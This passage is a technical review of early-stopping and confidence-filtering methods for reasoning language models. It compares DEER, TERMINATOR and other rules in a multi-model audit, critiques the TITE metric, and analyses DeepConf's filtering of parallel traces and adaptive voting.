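Savings can be larger on MMLU because many of its questions ask for facts. If the model knows the fact, it can often choose the right option almost at once, so the rest of the trace adds little. On a hard mathematics problem, the model has to work out the answer, so there is less to cut. Liu and Wang measured how much of a trace R1-Distill-Qwen-32B needed before its answer stopped changing. The most common value was close to zero on Natural Questions, about 80% on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 90% on GPQA-Diamond and AIME. They measured this on finished traces, so a rule that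 has to decide while the trace is still running would save less.

### Thresholds, probe costs and other tasks

Researchers who propose a stopping rule usually choose their own settings, comparison methods and way of counting tokens. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) point out that the published rules have been tested differently, and ask whether the savings remain after counting the computation used by the checks.

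The best threshold can vary a lot between tasks. Liu and Wang's trained detector used 0.50 on Natural Questions and GPQA-Diamond but 0.99 on GSM8K and MATH-500. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* tested confidence thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 and agreement over one to eight probe answers. It found no setting that was both safe and efficient. On OlympiadBench, even strict confidence thresholds often stopped traces too soon. On GPQA-Diamond, failures became rarer only when the savings became small. That paper proposes a rival method, but the pattern matches the losses on GPQA-Diamond in Hosseini and colleagues' table.

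If a reported saving leaves out the tokens used to check whether to stop, the rule can actually use more tokens than it saves. Hosseini and colleagues also tested Think or Not, a rule that explores several possible answers at each check. It shortened Qwen3-4B's traces from 8,344 to 6,595 tokens on average, but the checks raised the total to 11,668. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the total doubled. DEER's checks added only about 2% to the length of Qwen3-4B's traces.

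Most of the tests use mathematics or multiple-choice questions, where a probe answer is short and software can compare it with the previous one. In programming tasks, a probe answer might be a 300-token program, so ten checkpoints would add 3,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues propose generating the probe answer and the next part of the trace at the same time, which reduces waiting but not computation. EAT avoids long probe answers, but the first token of a program is little evidence of whether the rest will work.

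## Ten early-stopping methods compared on the same traces

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten stopping rules on identical text and counted the tokens used for checking. Most of the rules lost several points of accuracy on mathematics and science. The only rule whose accuracy consistently stayed close to that of full thinking saved very few tokens.

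### Replaying a stored trace

The audit runs each question through the model once and then applies every rule to the stored result:

1. The model thinks for up to 32,768 tokens and answers, and the software stores the whole trace.
2. The software goes through the trace from the start. Wherever a rule calls for a check, it closes the thinking at that point and generates the first 20 tokens of a probe answer (100 for code).
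3. All rules that check at that point use the same probe answer, apart from those that use hidden states.
4. When a rule stops the trace, the model writes a new final answer of up to 2,048 tokens, which the software grades.
5. A rule that never stops the trace gets the answer from full thinking.

Every rule is tested on the same thinking traces, so none can score higher because it happened to get a better trace. The final answers still vary by chance because the model generates them at a temperature of 0.6. Replay also can't test methods that change the trace, such as NoWait.

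The models were Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, R1-Qwen3-8B (an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1) and gpt-oss-20b at high effort. The mathematics and science group combined AIME 2026, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and 2,406 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The code group was 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. The factuality group was TruthfulQA and 4,507 two-choice questions from HaluEval, a hallucination test.

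Six of the ten rules are DEER, CoDE-Stop, Dynasor, answer convergence, Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR. The other four work as follows:

- PUMA, the method proposed in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, looks for redundant steps and then requires a stable, confident probe answer.
- EntroCut stops when the entropy of the probe answer is low.
- DTSR-1 asks the model to rate whether its reasoning is sufficient.
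- Statistical Early Exit tracks signs of uncertainty in the trace.

### What happened to accuracy

The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the five models. The hindsight oracle picks the shortest of twelve tested trace lengths that gives a right answer.

| Rule | Math and science, gpt-oss-20b | Math and science, Qwen3.5-4B | Code, gpt-oss-20b | Code, Qwen3.5-4B | Factuality, gpt-oss-20b | Factuality, Qwen3.5-4B |
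|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 38.1 | 46.9 | 38.5 | 25.4 | 53.6 | 52.4 |
| Full thinking | 82.4 | 80.2 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 61.1 | 56.9 |
| Hindsight oracle | 89.4 | 86.5 | 62.4 | 51.8 | 70.3 | 68.3 |
| Statistical Early Exit | 82.4 | 80.2 | 51.4 | 42.6 | 60.9 | 57.3 |
| PUMA | 79.9 | 65.1 | – | – | 60.5 | 51.7 |
| DEER | 77.3 | 68.6 | 52.8 | 37.0 | 59.4 | 46.5 |
| EntroCut | 77.3 | 70.0 | 47.8 | 32.3 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
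| Answer convergence | 74.1 | 65.6 | – | – | 60.9 | 53.3 |
| Dynasor | 70.9 | 51.9 | – | – | 61.0 | 51.0 |
| DTSR-1 | 70.4 | 52.9 | 46.4 | 29.0 | 60.0 | 49.0 |
| Thought Calibration | 66.1 | 30.8 | 45.8 | 32.3 | 60.2 | 49.2 |
| CoDE-Stop | 60.1 | 53.2 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 59.3 | 45.5 |
| TERMINATOR | 45.0 | 57.2 | 41.0 | 37.4 | 54.9 | 53.1 |

Averaged over all five models, full thinking scored 76.3% on mathematics and science. PUMA scored 70.7%, and DEER and EntroCut each scored 70.0%. CoDE-Stop scored 56.0% and TERMINATOR 44.9%, not far above the 38.6% the models scored without thinking.

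Statistical Early Exit lost no more than 1.4 points in any of the 15 combinations of model and subject. It did this by keeping most of the thinking, so its total token use was close to that of full thinking.

On code, DEER gained 1.8 points with gpt-oss-20b, which could be chance, and lost between 0.2 and 8.5 points with the other four models. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the checks for code because the first 20 tokens of a program are usually imports and a function header. They left out PUMA, Dynasor and answer convergence, which would have needed a complete program at every check.

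Thinking adds little on the factuality questions. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 52.4% to 56.9%, while DEER scored 46.5%. Turning thinking off would have used less compute than DEER and been more accurate. On R1-Qwen3-8B, however, DEER scored 56.5% on the same questions, compared with 54.0% for full thinking.

### An efficiency score that can favor hasty rules

To combine accuracy and cost in one number, Nguyen and colleagues propose Target-Integrated Token Efficiency (TITE). It sets a series of accuracy targets between the no-thinking accuracy a₀ and the oracle's accuracy a_H:

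a(q) = a₀ + q × (a_H − a₀), for q from 0.001 to 1

For each target, C(q) is the lowest token cost at which enough right answers are available. The software sorts the questions by what they cost and counts right answers until it reaches the target. The rule's efficiency at that target is

e(q) = min(1, C(q) for the oracle / C(q) for the rule)

or zero if the rule never reaches the target. TITE is the average of e(q) over 1,000 targets.

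Suppose a model gets 4 of 10 questions right without thinking and the oracle gets 8. The targets then require 5, 6, 7 or 8 right answers. (All the figures are invented.)

| Right answers needed | Oracle's cost | Careful rule's cost | Careful rule's efficiency | Hasty rule's cost | Hasty rule's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 2,400 | 0.25 | 600 | 1 |
| 6 | 800 | 3,200 | 0.25 | 800 | 1 |
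| 7 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.25 | not reached | 0 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.25 | not reached | 0 |

The careful rule gets 8 questions right and has a TITE of 0.25. The hasty rule gets 6 right and has a TITE of 0.50.

The same thing happened in the audit, where a combined policy that stops when DEER and EntroCut agree had the highest TITE (0.406) on mathematics and science with Gemma 4 E4B. Its accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 60.4% for full thinking. A rule with perfect efficiency on every target up to 45.8% and zero above it would score about 0.40, so the policy's TITE was close to the maximum for its accuracy. The low accuracy is puzzling, because a policy that requires both rules to agree should stop no earlier than either rule alone, yet it was more than 11 points less accurate than each of them. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the policy's settings by comparing TITE scores, which favors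 it over rules with fixed settings.

Another weakness of TITE is that the number of tokens used on wrong answers barely affects it. A rule could use 30,000 tokens on every question it gets wrong without lowering its score. A rule such as CoDE-Stop, which tries to stop early on traces that are unlikely to reach a correct answer, gets no credit for the tokens this saves.

DEER scores twice as high on TITE as Statistical Early Exit (0.381 against 0.191) on mathematics and science with gpt-oss-20b, but it answers 5 more questions in every 100 wrong. A user who needs to keep the accuracy of full thinking should therefore look at accuracy and total tokens separately.

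### How much of the oracle's lead is luck

The hindsight oracle beat full thinking in all 15 combinations of model and subject, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that early stopping has large unused potential. But the oracle is scored as correct on a question if any one of up to twelve attempts, at limits from 512 to 32,768 tokens, is right.

Lucky guesses help the oracle most on questions with two choices. Suppose a model always gets the same 55% of such questions right, always gets another 30% wrong and guesses at random on the other 15%. Its accuracy is then 62.5% at every thinking length. With twelve independent attempts, the oracle would find a right answer to practically all of the guessed questions and score 70%. On factuality, gpt-oss-20b actually scores 61.1% with full thinking and 70.3% with the oracle, so guessing on a modest share of questions could produce the whole gap. Real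 attempts on the same trace aren't independent, and many traces end before the longer limits, so luck helps the oracle less than in this example.

Taking fewer answers at each stopping point makes such an oracle look better. Guan and colleagues found a 9.0-point gap with 16 answers per point and an 11.1-point gap with 4. The audit used one answer per length on most benchmarks.

They also calculated how well an oracle could do if it chose one token limit for each question and applied it to all 16 traces, so that it couldn't pick out a single lucky answer. It reached an average accuracy of about 76%, compared with 72.3% for full thinking, and could match full thinking with 35% of the tokens. An oracle that chose a stopping point for each trace reached about 81% and could match full thinking with 14% of the tokens. Part of the difference between 76% and 81% is luck, and part reflects real differences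 between traces. The potential token savings are therefore much larger than the potential gains in accuracy, but achieving them would require knowing in advance how much thinking each question needs.

### Stopping too soon and losing right answers later

Nguyen and colleagues examined the failed stops for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B. For most rules, the most common failure was stopping before the model had a reliable answer. They also read 12 such traces, using annotations that GPT-6 Astra drafted and people checked. In 8 of the 12, the model first wrote the right result, or an equivalent diagnosis, near the point they were examining.

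In other cases, the model had a right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. To measure this, the researchers took every right answer obtained by one rule and checked the answers from rules that stopped the same trace later. The share of these later answers that were wrong ranged from 0.8% for gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2026 to 20.6% for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval. For gpt-oss-20b, it was 13.3% on GPQA-Diamond and 9.7% on LiveCodeBench.

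These rates include random variation in the answers. If a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly wherever the software stops it, 20% of the attempts that follow a right answer will be wrong, even though further thinking did no harm.

To address this problem, the researchers ran a second test in which they stopped traces at random points and generated eight answers at each. They then fitted an accuracy curve that never declines and simulated how often such a curve would appear to decline by chance. The observed drops in accuracy between earlier and later points were larger than the simulated ones by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and by 3.6 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. So further thinking does turn some right answers into wrong ones, but much less often than the 20.6% figure suggests. Because the average covers all pairs of points, it can hide large losses in a few traces.

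In one TruthfulQA trace, gpt-oss-20b first labeled options A and B both correct. It then raised a possible exception for trade secrets, questioned A and chose only B. Accuracy dropped and didn't recover.

Only 4 of the 14 traces in which accuracy collapsed showed the model visibly moving away from its earlier answer. In 7 the written answer stayed the same, and 3 were unclear. In traces where accuracy went up and down repeatedly, 23 of 56 reversals left the written answer unchanged. When the written answer stayed the same, the answer the model gave when forced to answer differed from it, so a rule that looks for a stable answer in the text would miss the change.

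### Thinking that continues in the answer

Models sometimes keep thinking after the end-of-thinking token. Nguyen and colleagues searched the final answers for thinking tags and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". These signs appeared in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after early stops, in about 20% of Gemma 4 E4B's after the earliest stops, and in almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. The word search overcounts somewhat, since "actually" can also appear in an ordinary explanation.

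*‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter sign, a second end-of-thinking token in the answer, which suggests that the model had still been thinking. They tested DEER and Dynasor on four models and five benchmarks. With DEER, a second token appeared on average in 1.3% of Qwen3-14B's answers, 16.3% of R1-Distill-14B's and 33.9% of QwQ-32B's. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-14B never produced a second token when it ended its own thinking, but it did so about 40% of the time when DEER removed at least 90% of the trace.

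The extra text can offset most of the saving. The table compares the change in thinking tokens with the change in thinking and answer tokens combined, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Rule | Accuracy (%) | Thinking tokens | Thinking and answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DEER | 51.7 → 42.5 | −26% | −19% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Dynasor | 51.7 → 43.2 | −48% | −36% |
| R1-Distill-14B | DEER | 76.9 → 73.3 | −22% | −4% |
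| R1-Distill-14B | Dynasor | 76.9 → 74.0 | −45% | −14% |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 83.5 → 82.9 | −32% | −26% |
| Qwen3-14B | Dynasor | 83.5 → 73.3 | −64% | −40% |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 83.1 → 83.2 | −44% | −9% |
| QwQ-32B | Dynasor | 83.1 → 84.2 | −57% | −25% |

QwQ-32B seems to lose no accuracy from early stopping, partly because it often keeps thinking in its answer. Koh and colleagues suppressed this continuation by increasing the model's attention to the inserted token. In the MATH-500 cases where R1-Distill-14B had continued after a DEER stop, this lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%, so some of the thinking that DEER cut off had been necessary.

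A simpler fix is to add a sentence before the token that introduces the answer. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER, this lowered the share of answers with a second token from 16.3% to 0.1% and cut the average answer length from 1,252 to 444 tokens. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 74.6%.

The audit limited final answers to 2,048 tokens, which may have been too low. Koh and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's answers averaged 2,282 tokens after a DEER stop. QwQ-32B wasn't in the audit, but if Qwen3.5-4B behaves similarly, the limit would have cut off some of its answers before they reached a result, which could explain part of its large losses. The limit may also have lowered the no-thinking scores, because models that skip the thinking block tend to reason at length in the answer.

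### Right answers with less reasoning behind them

A model can give the right answer after an early stop without having worked it out in full. Nguyen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash score, from 10 to 100, how well the reasoning before the stop supported the answer. They tested four stopping rules on four models and four benchmarks. The average score for right answers was lower than with full thinking in 63 of 64 comparisons.

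DEER lowered gpt-oss-20b's score from 85.2 to 66.3 on GPQA-Diamond and from 88.4 to 82.8 on LiveCodeBench. The largest drop was 73 points, for TERMINATOR with Qwen3.5-4B on TruthfulQA. This suggests that TERMINATOR stopped the model's reasoning almost at once and the model answered from memory or guessed.

The direction of the result isn't surprising, since a trace cut short will usually contain less justification. That loss matters to someone who wants to check a diagnosis by reading the trace, but not to someone who only needs the answer to a multiple-choice question. Full traces also have gaps. Among full-thinking outputs that scored below 50, the judge found that 49% contradicted the final answer and 36% lacked a sufficient derivation.

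### Settings that may have put some rules at a disadvantage

The audit gave each rule one main setting for all models, with adjustments for code, but the best setting varies between tasks. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026), the best threshold for one stopping rule was 1.0 for four of five models on MATH-500, but between 0.625 and 0.875 on GPQA-Diamond. Akgül and colleagues call fixed thresholds brittle across datasets and temperatures. Tuning might have improved some of the audit's results, but it probably would not have removed the trade-off, which remained at every threshold tested in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*.

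Some settings differ from those of the original papers in ways that could matter a lot:

- **CoDE-Stop.** The audit stopped a trace once its degeneration score reached 1.0. In Hosseini and colleagues' formula, a single unstable checkpoint already adds 1. Unless the audit scaled the score differently, the rule ended traces at about the first sign of low or falling confidence. That would explain why it lost 3 to 27 points on mathematics and science, compared with 1.5 to 5.2 points in Hosseini and colleagues' own tests.
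- **DEER.** The audit checked at "but" as well as "wait", and in Yang and colleagues' tests more frequent checks went with lower accuracy.
- **Answer convergence.** The audit required ten matching answers at intervals of 128 tokens, where Liu and Wang checked after every sentence. The wider spacing made the rule more cautious, and it avoided the collapse that Liu and Wang saw on hard mathematics.

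The audit's results for TERMINATOR look especially doubtful. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) report that their detector shortened traces by 14% to 55% on average and had one of the best combinations of accuracy and length in 14 of 16 model-benchmark pairs. They trained it on mathematics, code and science, and used a separate reasoning model to find where each final answer first appeared. For the audit, Nguyen and colleagues retrained it on mathematics alone and labeled the stopping points with a simpler procedure.

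Training only on mathematics is unlikely to explain the failure. When Nagle and colleagues trained a detector on one subject and tested it on another, it usually stopped later, which reduced the savings more than the accuracy. In the audit, the detector stopped much too early, even though three of the five benchmarks in the mathematics and science group are mathematics. With R1-Qwen3-8B, it scored 28.6%, barely above the 26.9% the model scored without thinking. A problem with the new labels or the retraining seems more likely. The result shows that the detector is hard to reproduce on a new model, but it is little evidence of how well a properly trained one would work.

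Comparisons run by a method's inventors have the opposite bias, because the inventors know how to get the best out of it. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026), for example, reports that its new rule is more accurate than DEER in most settings with similar or less compute.

The audit tested no large models. Its biggest, gpt-oss-20b, has about 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token. Koh and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and DEER lowered the accuracy of their two strongest models by less than a point. It lowered the accuracy of the audit's models by 3 to 12 points on mathematics and science. Stronger models may lose less accuracy when stopped early, but the two studies also used different checkpoints, answer limits and questions.

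### Comparison with the same token limit for every question

All these savings are relative to full thinking. Dong and colleagues compared stopping rules with the much simpler method of cutting every trace at the same number of tokens. They tested four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks, in 15 combinations.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers allowed every method to lose at most 5% of all questions. A question counts as lost if full thinking gets it right and the shortened trace gets it wrong. They used half of the questions to choose the setting that shortened thinking the most while passing a statistical test of this limit, then measured the saving on the other half. They repeated this for 50 random splits.

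The single-signal rules stop the model when one number crosses a threshold. Dong and colleagues used four such numbers: confidence, entropy, the count of matching answers in a row, and a jump in confidence. The trained rule combines eight features, including confidence, the stability of the answer and how often words such as "wait" appear. The table gives the percentage of tokens saved.

| Benchmark and model | Same limit for all questions | Best single-signal rule | Trained rule |
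|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6 | 38.5 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 18.3 | 10.2 | 28.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7 | 6.1 | 19.2 |
| Average of all 15 combinations | 20.5 | 12.5 | 22.7 |

The single-signal rules saved less than the uniform limit in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer needs a strict threshold to stay within the error limit, so it saves little. The statistical test also disadvantages these rules somewhat, because it is stricter when there are four signals to choose from. Probing doesn't explain the result, since checking at every point added at most 7.2% to the thinking tokens. The researchers tested the signals at 14 fixed points, so the results don't apply directly to DEER or the other published systems.

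The trained rule did clearly better than the uniform limit on mathematics with Qwen3 models, but averaged worse on MMLU-Pro with all four models. Neither is safe to reuse on a new task. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a method on one benchmark and used it on another, it lost more than 5% of the questions in 18 of 44 pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark kept losses within 5% in every pair.

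Dong and colleagues also show how much the savings depend on the way a service charges for checks. The audit assumed that each check could reuse the model's earlier computation for free. In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B had to work out a person's age from a ratio. It gave wrong answers when stopped after 0, 128, 256 and 384 tokens, and the right one after 512 and 768. Checking at each of these points and stopping at 768 takes 796 tokens in total, 25% fewer than the 1,065 for full thinking.

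Without that reuse, the software has to resend the trace for every check and every time thinking resumes, for a total of 3,328 input tokens. If input tokens cost a quarter as much as output tokens, this adds the equivalent of 832 output tokens and brings the total to 1,628, about 53% more than letting the model finish.

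## Using confidence to filter and cut off parallel traces

Stopping a single trace too early can lose the right answer. A system that generates many traces for the same question can use confidence with less risk, by dropping the least confident traces and taking a vote among the rest. The best-known method of this kind is DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*. In their tests it helped one model a lot and four others only a little. Other researchers' results range from a gain of almost 4 points over plain voting to a loss of 8.

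### Weighted votes and filters

In majority voting, every trace has one vote. DeepConf gives each trace a weight equal to its confidence C and adds up the weights behind each answer:

V(a) = sum of C over all traces that end with answer a

The answer with the largest total wins. C can be any number that describes a whole trace, such as its tail confidence or its lowest window confidence.

The next table shows two votes with five traces each. The right answer is 42, and the numbers in brackets are the traces' confidence. (All the figures are invented.)

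| Trace | Vote A | Vote B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 (17) | 36 (18) |
| 2 | 42 (16) | 36 (17) |
| 3 | 36 (11) | 42 (12) |
| 4 | 36 (10) | 42 (11) |
| 5 | 36 (9) | 42 (10) |
| Plain vote | 36 wins 3 to 2 | 42 wins 3 to 2 |
| Weighted vote | 42 wins 33 to 30 | 36 wins 35 to 33 |

Weighting votes by confidence corrects the result in vote A, where the two right traces have higher confidence than the three wrong ones. In vote B, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one because the wrong traces have higher confidence.

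When votes are weighted by confidence, two traces can outvote three only if their average confidence is more than 1.5 times as high. In Fu and colleagues' tests, weighting alone made almost no difference. Plain voting and voting weighted by whole-trace confidence both averaged 83.0% over 23 combinations of model and benchmark. Traces for the same question therefore probably seldom differ enough in confidence to change the result.

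DeepConf therefore also filters the traces, keeping only the most confident 10% or 90% for the weighted vote. With 512 traces, that leaves about 51 or 460.

A strict filter can overturn a large majority even if confidence separates right from wrong traces poorly. Suppose 300 of the 512 traces give the same wrong answer and 212 give the right one. If the filter keeps the 51 most confident traces, and these include 14% of the right traces and 7% of the wrong ones, the right answer wins 30 to 21. The filter can overturn a correct majority just as easily if the wrong traces are more confident.

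### Cutting off traces that look bad

Filtering finished traces saves no tokens, because the model has already written them. The online version of DeepConf cuts weak traces off while the model is still writing:

1. The model writes 16 complete warm-up traces for the question.
2. The software finds the least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens in each one and records its average confidence.
3. The software sets a threshold from these 16 values. The strict version uses the level that only the top 10% of the warm-up traces reach, and the lenient version uses the level that the top 90% reach.
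4. The model writes more traces. If the average over the latest 2,048 tokens falls below the threshold, the software cuts the trace off, and that trace gets no vote.
5. The finished traces vote, weighted by confidence. The process ends when one answer holds at least 95% of the total weight or when the number of traces reaches a limit, such as 512.

Suppose the strict threshold for a question is 13.5 and the lenient one is 9.5. If a new trace drops to 12 after 6,000 tokens, the strict version discards it there, while the lenient version lets it continue. (These figures are invented too.)

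DEER and similar rules stop a trace when high confidence suggests that the thinking is finished, and then prompt the model for its answer. DeepConf instead stops a trace when low confidence suggests that the thinking has gone wrong, and doesn't prompt for an answer. If DeepConf cuts off a good trace, it loses one vote among many. But it can't catch a trace that is confidently wrong, which runs to the end and gets a high weight in the vote.

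The threshold is set separately for each question, so a hard question doesn't lose all its traces just because the model is less confident throughout. But the cutoff is relative, and the strict version is designed to discard about nine in ten of the later traces whether most of them are right or wrong.

With 16 warm-up traces, the strict threshold depends on the one or two most confident traces. Fu and colleagues also tried 8 and 32 warm-up traces, and accuracy usually stayed within one percentage point of the result from applying the same filter to finished traces.

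The filter uses the least confident stretch of each trace because confidence fell sharply around phrases such as "wait", "however" and "think again", and errors followed. But confidence may also fall when a model starts to correct a mistake, so a strict filter can discard useful corrections too.

### Accuracy with 512 traces

To test the filters, Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces per question, drew 512 of them at random, took a vote among those, and averaged the results of 64 such draws. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of plain voting and of a vote among the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence. DeepSeek-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

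| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 86.7 → 93.3 | 82.3 → 87.4 | 93.2 → 93.3 | 69.6 → 83.9 | 72.5 → 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.1 → 86.7 | 82.6 → 75.7 | 80.9 → 81.4 | 60.0 → 63.8 | 63.8 → 65.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3 → 89.4 | 80.1 → 80.2 | 93.3 → 91.2 | 63.3 → 62.9 | 72.2 → 72.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.7 → 96.7 | 95.3 → 95.9 | 87.3 → 84.6 | 89.9 → 88.2 | – |
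| gpt-oss-120b | 96.7 → 97.4 | 97.0 → 99.9 | 86.7 → 89.4 | 92.9 → 88.9 | – |

The paper's best-known result is gpt-oss-120b's score of 99.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 97.0% for plain voting and 91.8% for single attempts. The contest has 30 problems, so the gain over plain voting is about one more problem solved. The 99.9% came from the best of nine top-10% filters that the researchers tried on this model and contest. The other eight scored between 97.4% and 99.4%.

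On HMMT, the same filter lowers the same model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%, a loss of about one problem. Ranking the traces by average confidence instead of tail confidence lowers accuracy to 80.3%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to the model's overconfidence on problems it gets wrong, and recommend keeping 90% of the traces when stability matters. This is safer but improves accuracy very little. With tail confidence, it averaged 83.3% over the 23 combinations, compared with 83.0% for plain voting.

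Keeping only the top 10% of traces gave an average of 84.5%, a gain of 1.5 points. Most of that gain came from DeepSeek-8B, which improved by an average of 5.5 points, while the other four models improved by an average of 0.4.

DeepSeek-8B and Qwen3-8B have the same size and architecture, and plain voting gives them nearly the same score on AIME 2025. The filter raised DeepSeek-8B's score by 5 points but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 7. When Fu and colleagues instead ranked traces by their lowest-confidence window, Qwen3-8B's best score on AIME 2025 fell from 82.6% with no filter to 79.5% when they kept half the traces and 77.9% when they kept a tenth. Someone using the method on new problems would need a set of questions with known answers to learn whether the filter helps or hurts a given model.

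In these tests, filtering traces by confidence in their first tenth averaged 81.9% accuracy, worse than plain voting. Filtering by the window where confidence was lowest averaged 84.4%, almost the same as filtering by tail confidence. The online version can therefore use the lowest window, which the software can calculate while the model is writing, with little loss of accuracy.

### What the online version saves

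The next table shows results for the strict online version with a limit of 512 traces. Each cell lists accuracy with plain voting, accuracy with DeepConf, and the change in tokens, in that order.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 86.7 → 92.5 (−78%) | 82.3 → 86.4 (−69%) | 93.3 → 93.3 (−70%) | 69.8 → 77.6 (−64%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8 → 89.5 (−67%) | 80.1 → 80.2 (−53%) | 93.3 → 92.4 (−56%) | 63.4 → 64.5 (−44%) |
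| gpt-oss-120b | 96.7 → 97.0 (−80%) | 97.1 → 97.9 (−85%) | 83.8 → 83.4 (−73%) | 92.8 → 92.0 (−76%) |

DeepConf is more accurate than plain voting in eight of these twelve cases, equal in one and less accurate in three. With two more models and GPQA-Diamond added, it is more accurate in 15 of 23 comparisons, equal in one and less accurate in seven. For the two gpt-oss models, the gains and losses cancel out. In the first twelve cases, the lenient version saved 19% to 59% of tokens, and its accuracy stayed within 2 points of plain voting.

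Some of these differences are smaller than an inconsistency within the paper. For gpt-oss-120b on BRUMO, Fu and colleagues report 86.7% for plain voting with 512 traces in their test of the filters but 83.8% in their test of the online version. Averaging 64 draws should have removed nearly all random variation between the two figures.

DeepConf's largest token saving, 84.7% for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, is relative to 512 full traces, so the remaining 15.3% is equivalent to about 78 traces. DeepConf used about 1.6 million tokens per question and was right 97.9% of the time, compared with about 21,000 tokens and 91.8% for a single attempt. The 16 warm-up traces alone use 16 times as many tokens as one attempt, so DeepConf can't use as few tokens as a single trace.

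A vote among 512 traces is also an easy baseline to beat on token use. Fu and colleagues note that plain voting's accuracy often levels off as the number of traces grows, so a user could often generate fewer traces and lose little accuracy. They also compared token use at equal accuracy, with limits from 32 to 512 traces. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and contest, the strict version never matched plain voting's accuracy with fewer tokens.

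The token savings come partly from cutting traces off and partly from ending the vote once the answers agree. The next table shows the two effects separately, in millions of tokens for all 30 problems of a contest.

| Version, model and contest | 512 full traces | With weak traces cut off | With the vote also stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 355 | 151 | 78 |
| Strict, DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 449 | 191 | 160 |
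| Strict, Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 200 | 140 | 66 |
| Strict, Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 276 | 190 | 155 |
| Lenient, Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 200 | 194 | 88 |

Cutting traces off saved more than half of the tokens with DeepSeek-8B, but only about 30% with Qwen3-32B. If the strict version discarded nine in ten of the later traces, it typically stopped a discarded trace about a third of the way through with DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024 and two thirds of the way through with Qwen3-32B. This may be because confidence drops later in Qwen3-32B's traces.

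Stopping the vote halved the remaining compute on AIME 2024 but reduced it by less than a fifth on HMMT, where the problems are harder and the traces agree less. In the lenient version, cutting traces off saved only 3% in this case, and stopping the vote produced nearly all of the saving.

Fu and colleagues calculated these savings from stored traces and checked for agreement before each new trace. A service that runs hundreds of traces at once to answer faster would save less from stopping the vote early, because it would have generated much of the text before it could count enough votes to stop.

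### Stopping a vote without using confidence

Plain voting can also stop early. Fu and colleagues compared DeepConf with a plain vote that always uses all 512 traces, so stopping that vote early would achieve part of DeepConf's reported saving without any confidence signal.

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which checks after each trace whether the leading answer is likely to stay in front. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) uses the same rule and states it in a simple form. Let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer, v₂ the number for the runner-up, and θ the leader's true share of the votes for these two answers. If every value of θ was equally likely at the start, the votes lead to this distribution:

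θ ~ Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1)

The software calculates the probability that θ is above one half, and stops when this probability passes a chosen level. Some examples:

| Votes for the leader and the runner-up | Probability that the leader stays in front |
|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 94% |
| 4 and 0 | 97% |
| 5 and 1 | 94% |
| 6 and 1 | 96% |
| 10 and 8 | 68% |
| 13 and 3 | 99% |

With a threshold of 95%, the vote ends after four traces if they all agree, or after seven if one differs. On average, the method needed 3.3 times fewer traces than a fixed-size vote, and up to 7.9 times fewer in some cases.

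Stopping this soon carries a small risk. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, its first four traces will all be wrong in 2.6% of cases, and the vote will end with an answer that a longer vote would probably have rejected.

DeepConf's rule is much stricter because it depends on the leader's share of the vote, not on how certain the lead is. With equal weights, 13 votes against 3 give the leader a share of 81%, so generation continues. If the split stays near 80 to 20, DeepConf uses all 512 traces, even though the winner was clear after 16. Combining DeepConf's filter with the Beta rule might save more tokens, at least on questions where two answers keep appearing.

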